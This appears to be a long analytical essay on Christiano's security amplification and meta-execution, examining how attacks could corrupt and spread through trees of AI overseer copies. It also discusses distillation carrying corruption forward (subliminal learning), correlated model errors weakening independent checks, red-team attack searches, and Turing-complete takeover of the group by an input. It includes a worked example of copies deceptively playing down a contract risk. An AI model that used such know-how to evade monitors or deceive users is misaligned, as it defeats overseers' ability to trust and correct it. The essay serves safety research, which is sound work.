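A corrupted copy can do harm without corrupting others. Suppose an attack on page 90 of the supply contract corrupts the copy that checks the definitions. That copy might report that the definitions are harmless, and the adviser above it might believe the report and recommend signing. The adviser would be mistaken but still trying to help, so it would welcome a second check that could reveal the false report. The corruption spreads only if the report also corrupts the adviser, for example by including the attack text.

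Answers travel up the tree, and each copy normally reports to just one other. An attack that starts at the bottom must therefore corrupt every copy on its way to the top. A tree with two helpers per copy and about a million copies has 20 levels, so the attack needs 19 successful steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the attack reaches the top 13.5 percent of the time. At 0.5, it does so about twice in a million attempts. An attack that starts near the top needs far fewer steps, so it is more likely to succeed.

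A corrupted copy can pass the attack down the tree by creating new helpers and putting the attack into the questions it sends them. These helpers report only to the copy that corrupted them, so downward spread alone does not take the corruption outside that branch. It becomes dangerous after the attack has moved up a level, because the corrupted parent can then question helpers in other parts of the tree. Corruption can also spread if the system stores a corrupted answer to save effort, since every copy that later needs that answer may read the same text.

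A simple branching model combines these routes. It is an illustration, not an estimate of how any real group behaves. Suppose m copies read something from each corrupted copy, and each reader becomes corrupted with probability q. On average, one corrupted copy then corrupts mq others. After k steps, the expected number of newly corrupted copies is

(mq)ᵏ.

If mq is below 1, the corruption tends to die out. With ten readers and a 5 percent chance for each, mq is 0.5, and a single corrupted copy leads to an average of two corrupted copies in total, including itself. If the chance rises to 20 percent, mq is 2, and the expected number of new cases at the tenth step is 1,024. Even then, the corruption has about a 16 percent chance of dying out, usually because the first few copies fail to pass it on.

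The model assumes that each reader has an independent chance of being corrupted, which suits different people better than copies of one person. If a message contains a complete attack, nearly every copy that reads it will become corrupted. The main uncertainty is then whether the corrupted copy can get a complete attack into the message, so q describes the channel between the copies more than the reader.

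A limit on bandwidth works mainly by reducing q. If the shortest attack needs a page and each copy may read only a few words, a corrupted copy cannot pass the attack on. The limit also makes the first corruption less likely, because the copies read the user's documents in equally small pieces. It does not reduce m, though, and may increase it, because dividing the work into smaller pieces requires more copies and more messages between them. If a limit cut q to a tenth but gave each copy five times as many readers, mq would fall only by half.

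An attack can also be spread over several short messages. The commenter who doubted that good character was enough observed that a 280-character message only has to make the parent curious enough to ask another question, and the next reply can continue the argument. Security amplification, the search for a way to make the whole group harder to attack than any one of its members, needs more than short messages.

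Some harmful patterns may be short enough to pass anyway. Another commenter under Udell's paper thought that the comparison with engineered attacks was misleading and that HCH might instead fall into self-reinforcing habits. For example, very sad text may lead its reader to write more sad text. Such a pattern can recover from small changes because each reader's ordinary reactions push the next message back toward it. An engineered string is more fragile, since one altered character might spoil it. In a contract review, the pattern could be suspicion. One adviser asks what the supplier is hiding, the helper assumes that something is hidden, and its reply leads to more suspicious questions. Everyone may still be trying to help, so this need not be corruption in the strict sense. But a few words can carry the suspicion, and the group could give bad advice even without an opponent.

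### Corruption through training

Corruption can also spread from one round to the next through distillation. The new model learns from the group's answers, so if corrupted copies wrote many of them, it may learn to behave the same way. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that removing harmful answers before training may not be enough to prevent this.

Researchers gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a second model, initially identical to the first, on these lists, and it also came to prefer owls. A model with harmful tendencies passed them on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations from its lists. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had not started out identical. A model that was shown the lists as part of a question, but not trained on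 them, did not pick up the trait.

Limiting what an overseer reads, as low-bandwidth schemes do, cannot block a signal that acts only when a model trains on the data. Amplification may be exposed to such a signal because each round trains a model on its predecessor's output, and the designers may start every round from the same original model. To reduce the risk, they could use a different starting model or rewrite the answers before training. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that even small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed the effect. The effect also requires a model that already has the unwanted trait, so it explains how corruption could persist after an attack but not how the first copy becomes corrupted.

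### Whether anything independent would stop it

The usual protection against one bad adviser is to consult another, but this helps less if both are likely to go wrong in the same cases. Copies of one person share the same weaknesses, so designers might use several different AI systems instead. Evidence from language models suggests that the errors of different systems are also correlated, so consulting several gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

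*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

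*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. Adding the other models' votes made the result worse because the weaker models tended to outvote the best one with the same mistake.

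Forecasts show how little a second opinion can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies over 568 questions. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. For human forecasters the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as

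n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. A tree that contained different people would therefore probably resist some attacks better than a tree of copies, although an argument that convinces most people would still get through.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes by models that had not been attacked. The models answered separately, so mistakes did not spread between them. The results are therefore relevant only to whether different advisers can serve as independent checks. They show that a group of advisers can look varied and still share weaknesses. An attacker who looked for a shared weakness could do more damage than the average figures suggest.

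The problem remains when one system judges another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An adviser who reviews a copy's work could fail in the same way. Udell nevertheless thought that a deliberate search for corruption should have an advantage over attacks that arise by accident. He discussed a proposal by Christiano in which extra copies check the others' work for signs of corruption, and the system removes any copy that looks suspicious. This would roughly double the resources needed.

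Reviewing a corrupted copy's work is difficult because evidence of an attack may contain the attack. If page 90 corrupted the copy that read it, a reviewer who reads the full record of that copy's work will also read page 90. Reviewers who see only short extracts would be safer but might not recognise what happened. Saunders suggested to Udell that two AI systems could argue in front of a human judge about whether a question was too manipulative for a copy to read. The judge might then learn that a question was dangerous without seeing all of it, as long as the arguments were not themselves attacks.

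Some methods give a firmer guarantee, but it depends on an assumption that an attack can break. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes combining several models by favouring outputs that more than one might produce. If the models have nothing in common, the system declines to answer. The method can guarantee safety if more than half of the models are good, even when an adversary controls the rest. If the models are copies of one overseer, an attack that corrupts one copy will corrupt every other copy that sees it, so the good models are no longer a majority. The guarantee could still be useful if the designers combined models with different weaknesses, or gave each model a different part of the input.

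An ordinary program can check some answers without relying on judgment. If the group claims to have found two numbers that multiply to a given larger number, the program can multiply them, and no argument will change the result. Most work meant for amplification, including advice on the contract, has no such test.

The claim that nothing independent would stop the corruption is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is reasonable for a group made up only of copies of one person and working on tasks without an outside test. The designers of such a group would have to add an independent check from outside it. According to Saunders, Christiano also thought that special training to improve the distilled model's worst-case behaviour might make high-bandwidth oversight safe, even if the overseer remained vulnerable to attack.

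## The argument that small inputs make the group harder to attack

In October 2016 Christiano described a problem he called security amplification, which is to combine many copies of an overseer into a group that is harder to attack than any one copy. Voting cannot achieve this, because an attack corrupts every copy that sees it. Christiano hoped the group could do it by dividing the work, which would have to be split so that no copy ever sees a complete attack.

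Christiano measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. He thought this more meaningful than the share of inputs that do so, because nobody will come across an attack that takes an exponential amount of work to find. He also wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty. If finding an attack on one copy takes a day, twenty rounds that each double the time raise it to almost 2,900 years, while twenty rounds that each add a day raise it to only three weeks.

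Distillation after each round would limit the computation needed. The models don't have to become more capable, since the aim is only to remove weaknesses that the first model inherited from its human overseer. That overseer must already be fairly hard to corrupt, and Christiano did not expect the method to help if random inputs often corrupted them.

Another reason he wanted a secure overseer was that a powerful AI searching for whatever earns the most approval will tend to find inputs that make the overseer approve for bad reasons. If no feasible search could fool the overseer, designers could let the AI search as widely as an unaligned competitor would.

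### A measure of how simple a question is

In 2018 Christiano set out an argument that such a group might be possible. He defined a query as anything one can ask a person over a text channel, including the whole exchange that follows. Suppose each query has a complexity k. A large group answers a complex query by repeatedly splitting it into simpler ones until it reaches foundational queries, which are too simple to split. Let k⁰ be the complexity of these foundational queries and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one person.

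If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can split any query of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece is below kᴬ and therefore safe. An attack on the group must then be more complex than an attack on one person. Designers could then build groups out of groups, and the simplest attack would become more complex each time, until nobody could find one.

Christiano listed five things that the argument needs:

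1. a procedure for splitting queries;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. a reason to think that every query above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones;
4. a reason to think that every query below k⁰ is safe;
5. a reason to think that the group is corrigible as long as all its members are.

He proposed meta-execution as the procedure. In meta-execution, copies pass each other pointers to material they haven't read. The search for a threat in a long letter showed that this can work in a simple case, provided somebody has found the right questions for the copies to ask.

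To measure complexity, Christiano imagined being asked to pick a query at random. He would think of all the ways to do so that are not actively malicious, and use one of them at random. He might type a random string 5 percent of the time, ask about something in his own life 2 percent of the time, and 15 percent of the time arrange all possible questions in a hierarchy and toss a coin at each branch. The method that matters most for the argument, which he assumed he would use half the time, is to pick a random query, imagine answering it, and choose one of the subqueries that came up.

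µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, and the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20.

The measure also applies when chance or an opponent determines what a copy reads. If queries reach the copy with probabilities η(Q), the complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries Q. A complexity of k bits means that someone would have to draw about 2ᵏ queries from µ to obtain one sample from η, so it indicates how much selection has gone into the queries. An attacker who searches through a billion ordinary queries and sends the most harmful one applies about 30 bits of selection.

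An attack can therefore be at most 2ᵏ times as likely under η as under µ. Suppose attacks make up one in a trillion of the queries that µ produces, and the queries reaching each copy have a complexity of 20 bits. Each copy then has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of receiving an attack. A group of ten million copies could still contain up to ten corrupted members on average, so the threshold kᴬ is less sharp than the basic argument implies. A large group has to stay well below it, or use reliability amplification to contain the few copies that fail.

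Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected that someone could improve it. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions that forms a small-set expander, which roughly means that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of original questions. He invited others to take up the analysis.

Under this definition, Christiano's figure of 10⁸ queries counts draws from µ rather than members of a fixed set, so Saunders's conversions into words and pixels are only approximate. A fixed set of short inputs is easier to picture and enforce, but a short input is not always typical of µ.

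The question "when did the first world war begin" has 34 characters and would carry about 162 bits if all strings of that length were equally likely. But if a person inventing queries would think of it once in a million attempts, its complexity is only 20 bits. The string "xqzvkj" has six characters, yet its complexity is about 33 bits even if all of Christiano's random strings were six characters long. A six-character limit would allow the nonsense string and exclude the ordinary question. Saunders's limit can therefore admit inputs that a search through 10⁸ typical queries would probably never have tried.

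### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Suppose a copy working on the query Q sends a helper the subquery Q′. The subquery is simpler than Q if many other queries could have led to it. Christiano's example was "when did [a] happen?", where [a] points to some event. A copy might send this question because the user wants to know whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

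Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the queries that can lead to Q′, and suppose each of them leads to N subqueries. Half the time, µ picks a query and then one of its subqueries at random. So

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Let p be the share of this sum that belongs to Q, the query that actually led to Q′. This is the probability that someone who saw only Q′ and guessed Q would be right. The inequality then becomes

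k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) + log₂(2N) − log₂(1/p).

The last term is how much information about Q the subquery discards. If N is 16, log₂(2N) is 5, so each subquery must discard about 5 bits to be certain of being simpler than the original, which means that someone who sees only the subquery must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. If a thousand equally likely queries lead to "when did [a] happen?", the subquery discards about 10 bits and is at least 5 bits simpler than any of them.

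Pointers let a copy discard this much information. A copy can ask whether {part} contains a threat, where {part} is a pointer to text in a letter. This discards nearly everything about the letter, because the same question could concern any text. If the copy instead pasted the whole letter into each subquery, it would discard nothing about the letter, and its subqueries could be as complex as the letter.

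Christiano expected real cases to be more favourable than the inequality suggests. The original query is usually uncertain, which effectively increases the number of queries that could have led to the same subquery. A subquery may also be so ordinary that people would think of it without starting from any larger question.

Making each subquery only slightly simpler than its parent may still not be enough in practice. Suppose a group has to reduce a query of 100 bits to pieces of 27 bits, and each copy sends 16 subqueries. If every subquery discards 8 bits, complexity falls by at least 3 bits at each level, so the group might need as many as 25 levels, with about 10³⁰ copies at the bottom. If every subquery discards 25 bits, four levels are enough, with 65,536 copies at the bottom.

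Repeated rounds of training should avoid the worst of this extra computation, because a trained model can answer a subquery without running the whole tree below it. Christiano pictured a group that first learns to handle a thousand-word message one sentence at a time, and later each sentence one word at a time. The copies can take more care with smaller tasks.

### Searching for attacks on one person

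The claim that simple queries are safe depends on who reads them. Christiano had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who knows about every danger anyone has thought of. He suggested that a red team, people who play the part of attackers, could try a huge number of queries to find out how complex an attack on such a person must be.

He estimated that a person who produces one query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce about two million. He also suspected that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. The table shows how long ten people would need at different success rates.

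| Advantage over random sampling | Time to cover the equivalent of 10⁸ queries | Time to cover the equivalent of 10³⁰ queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years | 5 × 10²³ years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 5 × 10²² years |
| 100 times | 6 months | 5 × 10²¹ years |
| 1,000 times | 18 days | 5 × 10²⁰ years |

A search equivalent to 10⁸ queries is therefore realistic, and Christiano thought people could carry it out while collecting training data. He would have been surprised if it produced an attack on a careful overseer. If it did, he expected that the designers could strengthen the overseer against that attack.

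Even a thousand people working for ten years with a thousandfold advantage would cover the equivalent of only 2 × 10¹² queries, or about 41 bits, which is far short of the upper figure of 10³⁰. People therefore cannot directly test most of the range between the two figures, where Christiano thought attacks might begin to appear. The thousandfold advantage is also a guess. A red team may be very good at finding blackmail and misleading arguments, but it has no advantage in finding a kind of attack that none of its members has imagined.

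Christiano treated the complexity of the simplest attack as equivalent to the number of queries someone would have to sample before finding an attack, but the two can differ a great deal. If there were a million different attacks of 40 bits each, a random search would find one after about a million queries, even though the simplest attack would still be 40 bits. A random search measures the total probability of all attacks. If 10⁸ random queries produced no attack, the testers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that attacks make up less than about three in 10⁸ of the queries from µ. This total is more useful than the complexity of the simplest attack because it limits how often the copies in a group can meet an attack.

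The testers would also have to recognise when an attack had worked. They would notice if a subject panicked or refused to continue, but an attack can also turn the subject against them, which gives the subject a reason to hide the change. Somebody would have to watch how the subject behaved on later tasks, preferably somebody who had not read the query that might have caused the change.

### Three attacks that the group would have to survive

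In 2016 Christiano tested the idea on three imagined weaknesses. He claimed only that meta-execution plausibly might deal with them.

In the simplest example, a copy fails whenever it reads or even thinks of a magic phrase, "not playing solitaire". The group does not know this, so it cannot filter out the phrase. Christiano ruled out making the group clever enough to discover its own weakness, because the method also has to protect against opponents cleverer than the group.

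With meta-execution, the copies could process the sentence through pointers, as they did with Dai's sentence about schoolchildren. This would let them work with its meaning without any one copy putting the three words together.

A copy might still come up with the phrase on its own while thinking about the meaning. Christiano suggested making the copies behave partly at random, so that an attacker would find it hard to force any particular unusual sentence. The attacker would then have to create a situation in which a copy was likely to think of the phrase despite these precautions, rather than simply writing it. If the phrase occasionally came up by chance, reliability amplification could deal with the few copies that failed. None of this would help if the dangerous phrase were as common as "one more". Christiano accepted this limit because someone with that weakness would not be secure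 enough to start with.

Small views protect best against a magic phrase, because its danger depends on the exact words and disappears when the copies split them up. They don't protect against an unreasonably compelling argument, because the danger is in its content, which the group must evaluate at some point even if the copies read one word at a time. Christiano imagined a copy that judges human arguments well but must now judge arguments from a much more intelligent source, some of which could convince it of almost anything.

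The copies could evaluate an argument abstractly. One copy might ask whether {x} follows from {a} and {b}, without opening any of the three pointers, and then consider whether a series of such steps ought to convince anyone. Christiano thought that people could find abstract procedures that were at least slightly more reliable than their immediate reaction to an argument. If an argument still misled the group, either one of its steps contained something unreasonably convincing or the summary of the steps was misleading. In the first case, the copies could split that step further.

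The second possibility could limit the whole method. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces a copy, still looks convincing when the copy examines an abstract account of its own reasoning, and looks convincing again when it examines that examination, and so on without end. In mathematical terms, this would be a fixed point, because repeating the process changes nothing. However many rounds of security amplification the designers ran, attacking the group would never be harder than finding such an argument.

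Christiano did not know what to make of this possibility. He found it very difficult to think of a plainly wrong argument that would survive every level of examination. If one did, he was not sure it should be called unreasonably convincing, since the copies would have accepted it for reasons they endorse on reflection. This is less reassuring when every examiner is a copy of the same person, since a mistake that person always makes can reappear at each level. However, Christiano thought it much more likely that meta-execution would be unable to evaluate arguments at all, so that people would have to read them whole.

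His last case was an appeal to a broken intuition. People make some judgments in a few seconds and cannot say how they reached them. Most of these judgments may be sound, but a few could be badly wrong. For example, someone considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture might panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could arrange a problem so that the most important step depended on a judgment like this.

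The group cannot look inside the intuition, but Christiano thought that it could still take precautions:

- It can ask the same question in many versions with different details.
- Before it asks, it can look for reasons why an intuition might be unreliable in this case.
- It can compare the reactions to a range of similar questions.
- It can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others.

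With the last of these precautions, a copy's panic would show only that a certain thought experiment makes people panic, which is worth knowing but doesn't require the group to obey. The precautions work well against a weakness that depends on wording. If the intuition is wrong in every version of the question, all the variations will produce the same error, and Christiano granted that only the broader checks would remain. He again doubted whether an error that survived all the checks should count as a vulnerability, though an outside observer who knew the right answer would count it as one.

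Christiano believed people could test much of this without waiting for powerful AI. Human volunteers could play the copies and try to judge arguments abstractly. They could also choose a simple idea and see whether the group could make decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone wrote the inputs to force it on them. Trying meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer had made him more optimistic about these claims, though he was unsure whether the method was a practical way to automate programming.

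### Whether well-behaved copies make a well-behaved group

The discussion so far is about keeping each copy safe. But a group can still work against its user even when every member is honest and helpful, and Christiano called this an important open question.

Selection is one way this could happen. Ideas and habits pass from copy to copy, and those that spread well become more common whether or not they help the user. Christiano worried that such a pattern might in time become a powerful planner with goals of its own, even though no copy had those goals. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he made the same point about people, writing that selection among ideas in a large enough group could produce systems with something like beliefs. He hoped that designers could treat the group as a single agent and apply reliability and security amplification to it. But he thought they lacked the tools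 to analyse such a group, and he found the problem confusing.

Small messages give only partial protection against this. A few words can pass on a habit such as suspicion. A pattern can also exist in how the messages fit together, without appearing in full in any one of them.

A group can also go wrong in how it splits a question. Suppose a copy wants to know what to do for the manufacturer with the supply contract. It first asks what the manufacturer wants and receives {V}, a pointer to a long description that includes steady supplies and low costs. It then asks what behaviour is best according to {V}. A helper that answers the second question literally might recommend playing down the risk in the delivery clause, because a worried manufacturer would hesitate and lose a profitable contract. Both questions seem harmless, but together they produce advice to deceive the user.

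In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano said the second question would never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and only a mild search for the best answer. The copy should instead ask what it ought to do given that {V} is its best guess about the user's values, which would give it a reason to check the guess with the user. If its reasoning led to a step such as making sure nobody could stop it, the copy should also recognise that the step was bad. He expected such a group to need more copies for the same performance, but hoped the trained model would need little extra computation to run.

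The mistake is easy to make. Dai had assumed that the description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, and that the second question would take this into account. He said he and Saunders had both found the example confusing. If two careful readers needed an explanation, we cannot expect an ordinary overseer to avoid the mistake through good sense alone. Christiano wrote that the overseer would have to understand what kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that he was hopeful mainly because he expected theoretical progress on this.

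Low bandwidth makes the problem harder to spot, because a helper that sees only the question "what is best according to {V}?" cannot tell how the group will use the answer. The question is harmless if the group only wants to predict which action the user would judge best, but it is dangerous if the group simply carries out the answer.

Eric Langlois raised a third difficulty, arguing that limiting what each copy sees does little to protect the system as a whole. His argument won $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Dai won $5,000 for his points about learning corrigibility in small pieces, and Saunders won $2,000 for clarifying a constraint on the design.

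Langlois observed that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, needs a tape of symbols and a record of its position on the tape, and the copies could keep each behind a pointer. Some arrangement of copies could therefore run an input as a program. Each copy would make only small, harmless-looking decisions, while the group did whatever the author of the input wanted.

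The designers would not build such an arrangement on purpose, and a framework that can run any program need not contain a group that runs every program it is given. But Langlois worried that systems often acquire this ability by accident. He pointed to return-oriented programming, a technique in which an attacker controls the order in which a program executes fragments of its existing code, without adding any new code. These fragments are often enough to perform any computation. He suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be vulnerable to something similar.

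Saunders added a point that Langlois included in his entry. The designers might have to accept that the group can run arbitrary programs, and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. But copies that see very little may be less able to notice such an input, so small views could make each copy more secure and the group less secure. A person who read the whole message might see at once that it looked like instructions for taking over the group, whereas a copy that saw three words of it would not.

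This is a serious objection to the fifth requirement, because the complexity measure covers only how hard it is to corrupt a single reader, not what a large number of uncorrupted readers might compute. The objection does not prove that security amplification is impossible. Ordinary computers can also run any program, yet people build systems on them that treat a document as data and do not execute it. Those systems depend on a carefully designed boundary between data and instructions, and a group that interprets free-form questions in natural language has no such boundary unless someone adds one.

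### Remaining gaps and the later history of the idea

Even successful security amplification would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Christiano noted that the learning process could add others, and that a model might be unable to represent or learn the secure behaviour it was meant to copy. Designers would have to solve these problems separately. They would also need another way to protect an overseer from the model it is training, because each round of distillation already depends on reliable oversight.

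Dai raised a related concern about mistakes in how tasks are split. Breaking a task into subtasks for meta-execution is much like writing a program, and programs contain bugs. Suppose the group's task is to score possible actions, and a bug makes it give a very high score to one harmful action in a million. The bug will hardly matter if the AI picks a few actions at random, but if it searches ten million actions for the highest score, it will almost certainly choose a harmful one.

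Christiano thought that aligned systems had to be able to search in this way to be competitive, and said that he mostly hoped to solve the problem through security amplification. Dai replied that he had already assumed a low-bandwidth overseer with security amplification, and was worried about flaws that meta-execution would introduce. The inputs that trigger such a flaw don't corrupt any of the copies. Every copy could answer its own question correctly and the group could still reach the wrong result because of how the questions fit together.

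Christiano later became less confident. In 2016 he called meta-execution a plausible approach to security amplification, though his largest uncertainty was whether it could work at all while keeping the group aligned. Even if it worked, he expected it to be difficult to tell whether the group had become more secure. He afterwards added a note saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution on its own "can't work". He gave no reason in the note and does not appear to have published one elsewhere.

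In the discussion of the prize, he linked to a comment that had ruled out some of his arguments about security amplification and forced him to lower his overall goals. He believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form. He also wrote that security amplification might be impossible, and listed this as one of the obstacles that might defeat his whole approach. In *Towards formalizing universality* he still wanted to restrict each person to a set of inputs small enough that they would behave reasonably on all of them. But he now wrote that further measures might be necessary, since a team could behave badly in "exotic corners" of its input space even if no member ever saw anything exotic. This note is compatible with the objections from Langlois and Dai, but neither objection is known to have prompted it.

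*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes the broader complaint that Christiano's answers to one objection often seemed to make another difficulty worse, and reports seeing no single version of the scheme in which all the parts worked together. The same problem arises in security amplification, where smaller messages protect individual copies but make it harder for them to recognise an attack on the group. More checks between copies could help with that, but they also add steps in which a mistake could occur. A workable combination may still exist, but answering each objection separately is not enough to show that it does.

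Interest in the idea later faded. In a comment on Christiano's 2016 text, Dai asked why people rarely discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more. He had searched the forum LessWrong and found only one passing reference to either term in the previous three years. He wondered whether researchers no longer considered the problem important, had found it too hard, or were too few to cover all the approaches to alignment. The only reply came from a reader who, speaking only for themselves, said the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, with no guarantee that the bureaucracy would behave well.

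## What an overseer with small inputs can no longer do

Small inputs would have a drawback even if nobody attacked the group. People have a great deal of tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't put into words, and they can often use it only when they can see the whole problem. If each copy sees only a fragment, this knowledge goes unused, however many copies there are.

### A translator who sees one word at a time

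Christiano generalized Dai's translation example. A person who has seen many pairs (x, f(x)), such as English phrases with their French translations, can learn to predict f(x) for a new x. They may be able to use this skill only by reading x and noticing what comes to mind, which is impossible if no copy of the person is allowed to read x.

The French sentence "Elle m'a posé un lapin" means "She stood me up", but its last word means "rabbit". A copy that sees only that word cannot know that the sentence is about a missed date. The group can still find the meaning if some copy asks whether "poser un lapin" is an idiom. Christiano expected the copies to rely heavily on questions of this kind. They would first work out what a text means and then how to express that meaning in English. They would ask questions that a fluent reader doesn't need to ask, such as whether a grammatical rule could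 have produced a phrase, where similar phrases occur in a large collection of texts, and whether a proposed meaning fits those cases.

Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks and accept the loss. Translation gets worse as each copy sees less of the sentence. After enough rounds nobody in the group knows any French, and the group's best advice is to consult a dictionary. This is the "impoverished overseer", and Christiano hoped it could regain the lost skill from outside sources. The group could study dictionaries and translated books or put questions to human translators, and the trained agent could store a compressed form of what it learned. In principle that store could hold anything an ordinary learning system would have picked up. But outside sources can contain attacks, so the group must weigh each source's benefit against its risk. Christiano said he had not removed this problem,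 though he had perhaps separated it from the problem of training the agent.

### What universality promises

This answer works only if the impoverished overseer is universal, which means that large enough groups of its copies can reach any level of ability. Otherwise, groups become more capable as they grow, but only up to some point.

A universal group can still lack knowledge, so it may fail at problems that a single person solves easily. A new computer is universal in a similar sense, because it can run any program, but it can't translate French until somebody supplies the program and the data. A universal group may also need an enormous number of copies, and it may use its ability against the people it serves, since universality concerns only what a group can do.

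Dai pointed out that to recover the lost skill by translating in explicit steps, the copies would need to know a good deal of linguistics, and perhaps to discover some that no linguist knows yet. Machine learning could already produce translators in 2018, but as far as Dai knew it could not produce a system that worked out translation from linguistic principles. Amplification might therefore require a skill that is harder to learn than translation itself. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on the scheme, and that it works only if learning all the subtasks is not much harder than learning the original task.

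Dai then suggested a case that seemed to break the restriction. A learning system can predict a property of a molecule from past measurements. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would divide the problem into steps of a physical simulation, which is much harder to learn than the prediction. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would first have to invent it. Christiano replied that the copies need no physics and only have to find the patterns that let the ordinary system predict well. Some of these patterns would have no structure that anyone could explain, and the designers would need a separate argument that using them was safe. This approach keeps the scheme competitive, but makes it rely again on the unexplained skill that splitting tasks was supposed to replace.

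Learning from mistakes raises a similar problem. When customers send back bad translations, training can adjust all the weights in a neural network that contributed to the errors. A tree of copies has no obvious way to do this. Saunders suggested that the group could start from the wrong answer and work backwards, asking at each step which replies should have been different. If the group broke a vase because no copy knew that vases are fragile, it could add that fact to a shared store, where the next copy to look up vases would find it.

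This works well for a missing fact. Dai asked what would happen if the group conducted a huge investigation of each of two readings of an ambiguous sentence and then chose the wrong one. A programmer looking for the fault would check the intermediate results and notice which sounded wrong, but this takes the feel for language that the copies have lost. Christiano did not expect to correct mistakes this way. He wanted the group to record its experiences, consult them in later decisions, and make fewer mistakes than an ordinary learner would. He granted that some trial and error was unavoidable, and that searching for trees that merely happen to perform well would bring back the usual dangers of machine learning.

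### Cats, pixels and faces

Vision is a harder test than translation, because hardly anyone can say how they recognise a cat. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes a comment in which Christiano tries this test with a game. He got the idea from Geoffrey Irving, who was then developing debate as a way to supervise AI. Two debaters see an image and try to convince a judge who can't see it. One claims that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other objects, the first supports the claim with a simpler one, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel.

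Christiano played three rounds and concluded that an honest debater wins quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images, because a group of copies can follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat. The copies have more work to do than the judge. If each claim halves the area in dispute, a debate about a 65,536-pixel image reaches one pixel in 16 steps, but a group that starts from the pixels may have to look at all of them.

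Three informal rounds are little evidence, and the judge in the game is not a low-bandwidth overseer. The judge hears a series of claims, and the one about the ear alone is 19 words long, too much for the lower mark of 27 bits. At that mark, the copies would have to split the claims as well as the image. OpenAI set up a debate closer to the limit, in which the debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit and the judge saw only six. Naming six positions in a grid of 28 by 28 takes at most 58 bits, so the judge's whole view falls roughly between Christiano's two marks. However, this judge was a program that had learned from many examples which digits such pixels suggest. Its knowledge was as tacit as a person's, so the debate can't show whether explicit steps could replace it.

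Dai replied with a different pair of categories. Suppose the photograph shows one of two women, Anna and Clara, who look very alike. Their friends can reliably tell them apart from small differences in features or proportions, but can't say what those differences are. An honest debater who recognises Anna can't support that with a simpler claim, and if a dishonest one insists that it is Clara, no single pixel will settle the dispute. Arguing down to pixels works only when people can state how the categories differ.

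Experiments on faces give this some support. *Can low level image differences account for the ability of human observers* (Wilbraham, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) compared several measures of how much two pictures of faces differ with how accurately people told each pair apart. People easily distinguished changes that affected identity from changes that did not, and none of the measures explained how. An adequate rule may still exist, since the study tested only some of the possible measures. But somebody would have to find that rule before a low-bandwidth group could use it, and the people who already have the skill can't state it.

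The group could find a rule without them if it had photographs labelled with the women's names. The copies could measure thousands of distances and angles and keep the ones that separated Anna from Clara. They would be doing machine learning by hand, and the human ability to recognise faces would contribute nothing. So the group loses the overseer's own skill but may still be able to do the task.

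### Whether being helpful is also a tacit skill

Labelled photographs let the copies check what they have learned about faces. Nothing comparable exists for checking whether an adviser is really being helpful, which makes it more serious that Dai extended the translation example to corrigibility. His argument has five premises:

1. Amplification relies on an idea of being helpful, and of leaving the user in control, that the human overseer already has.
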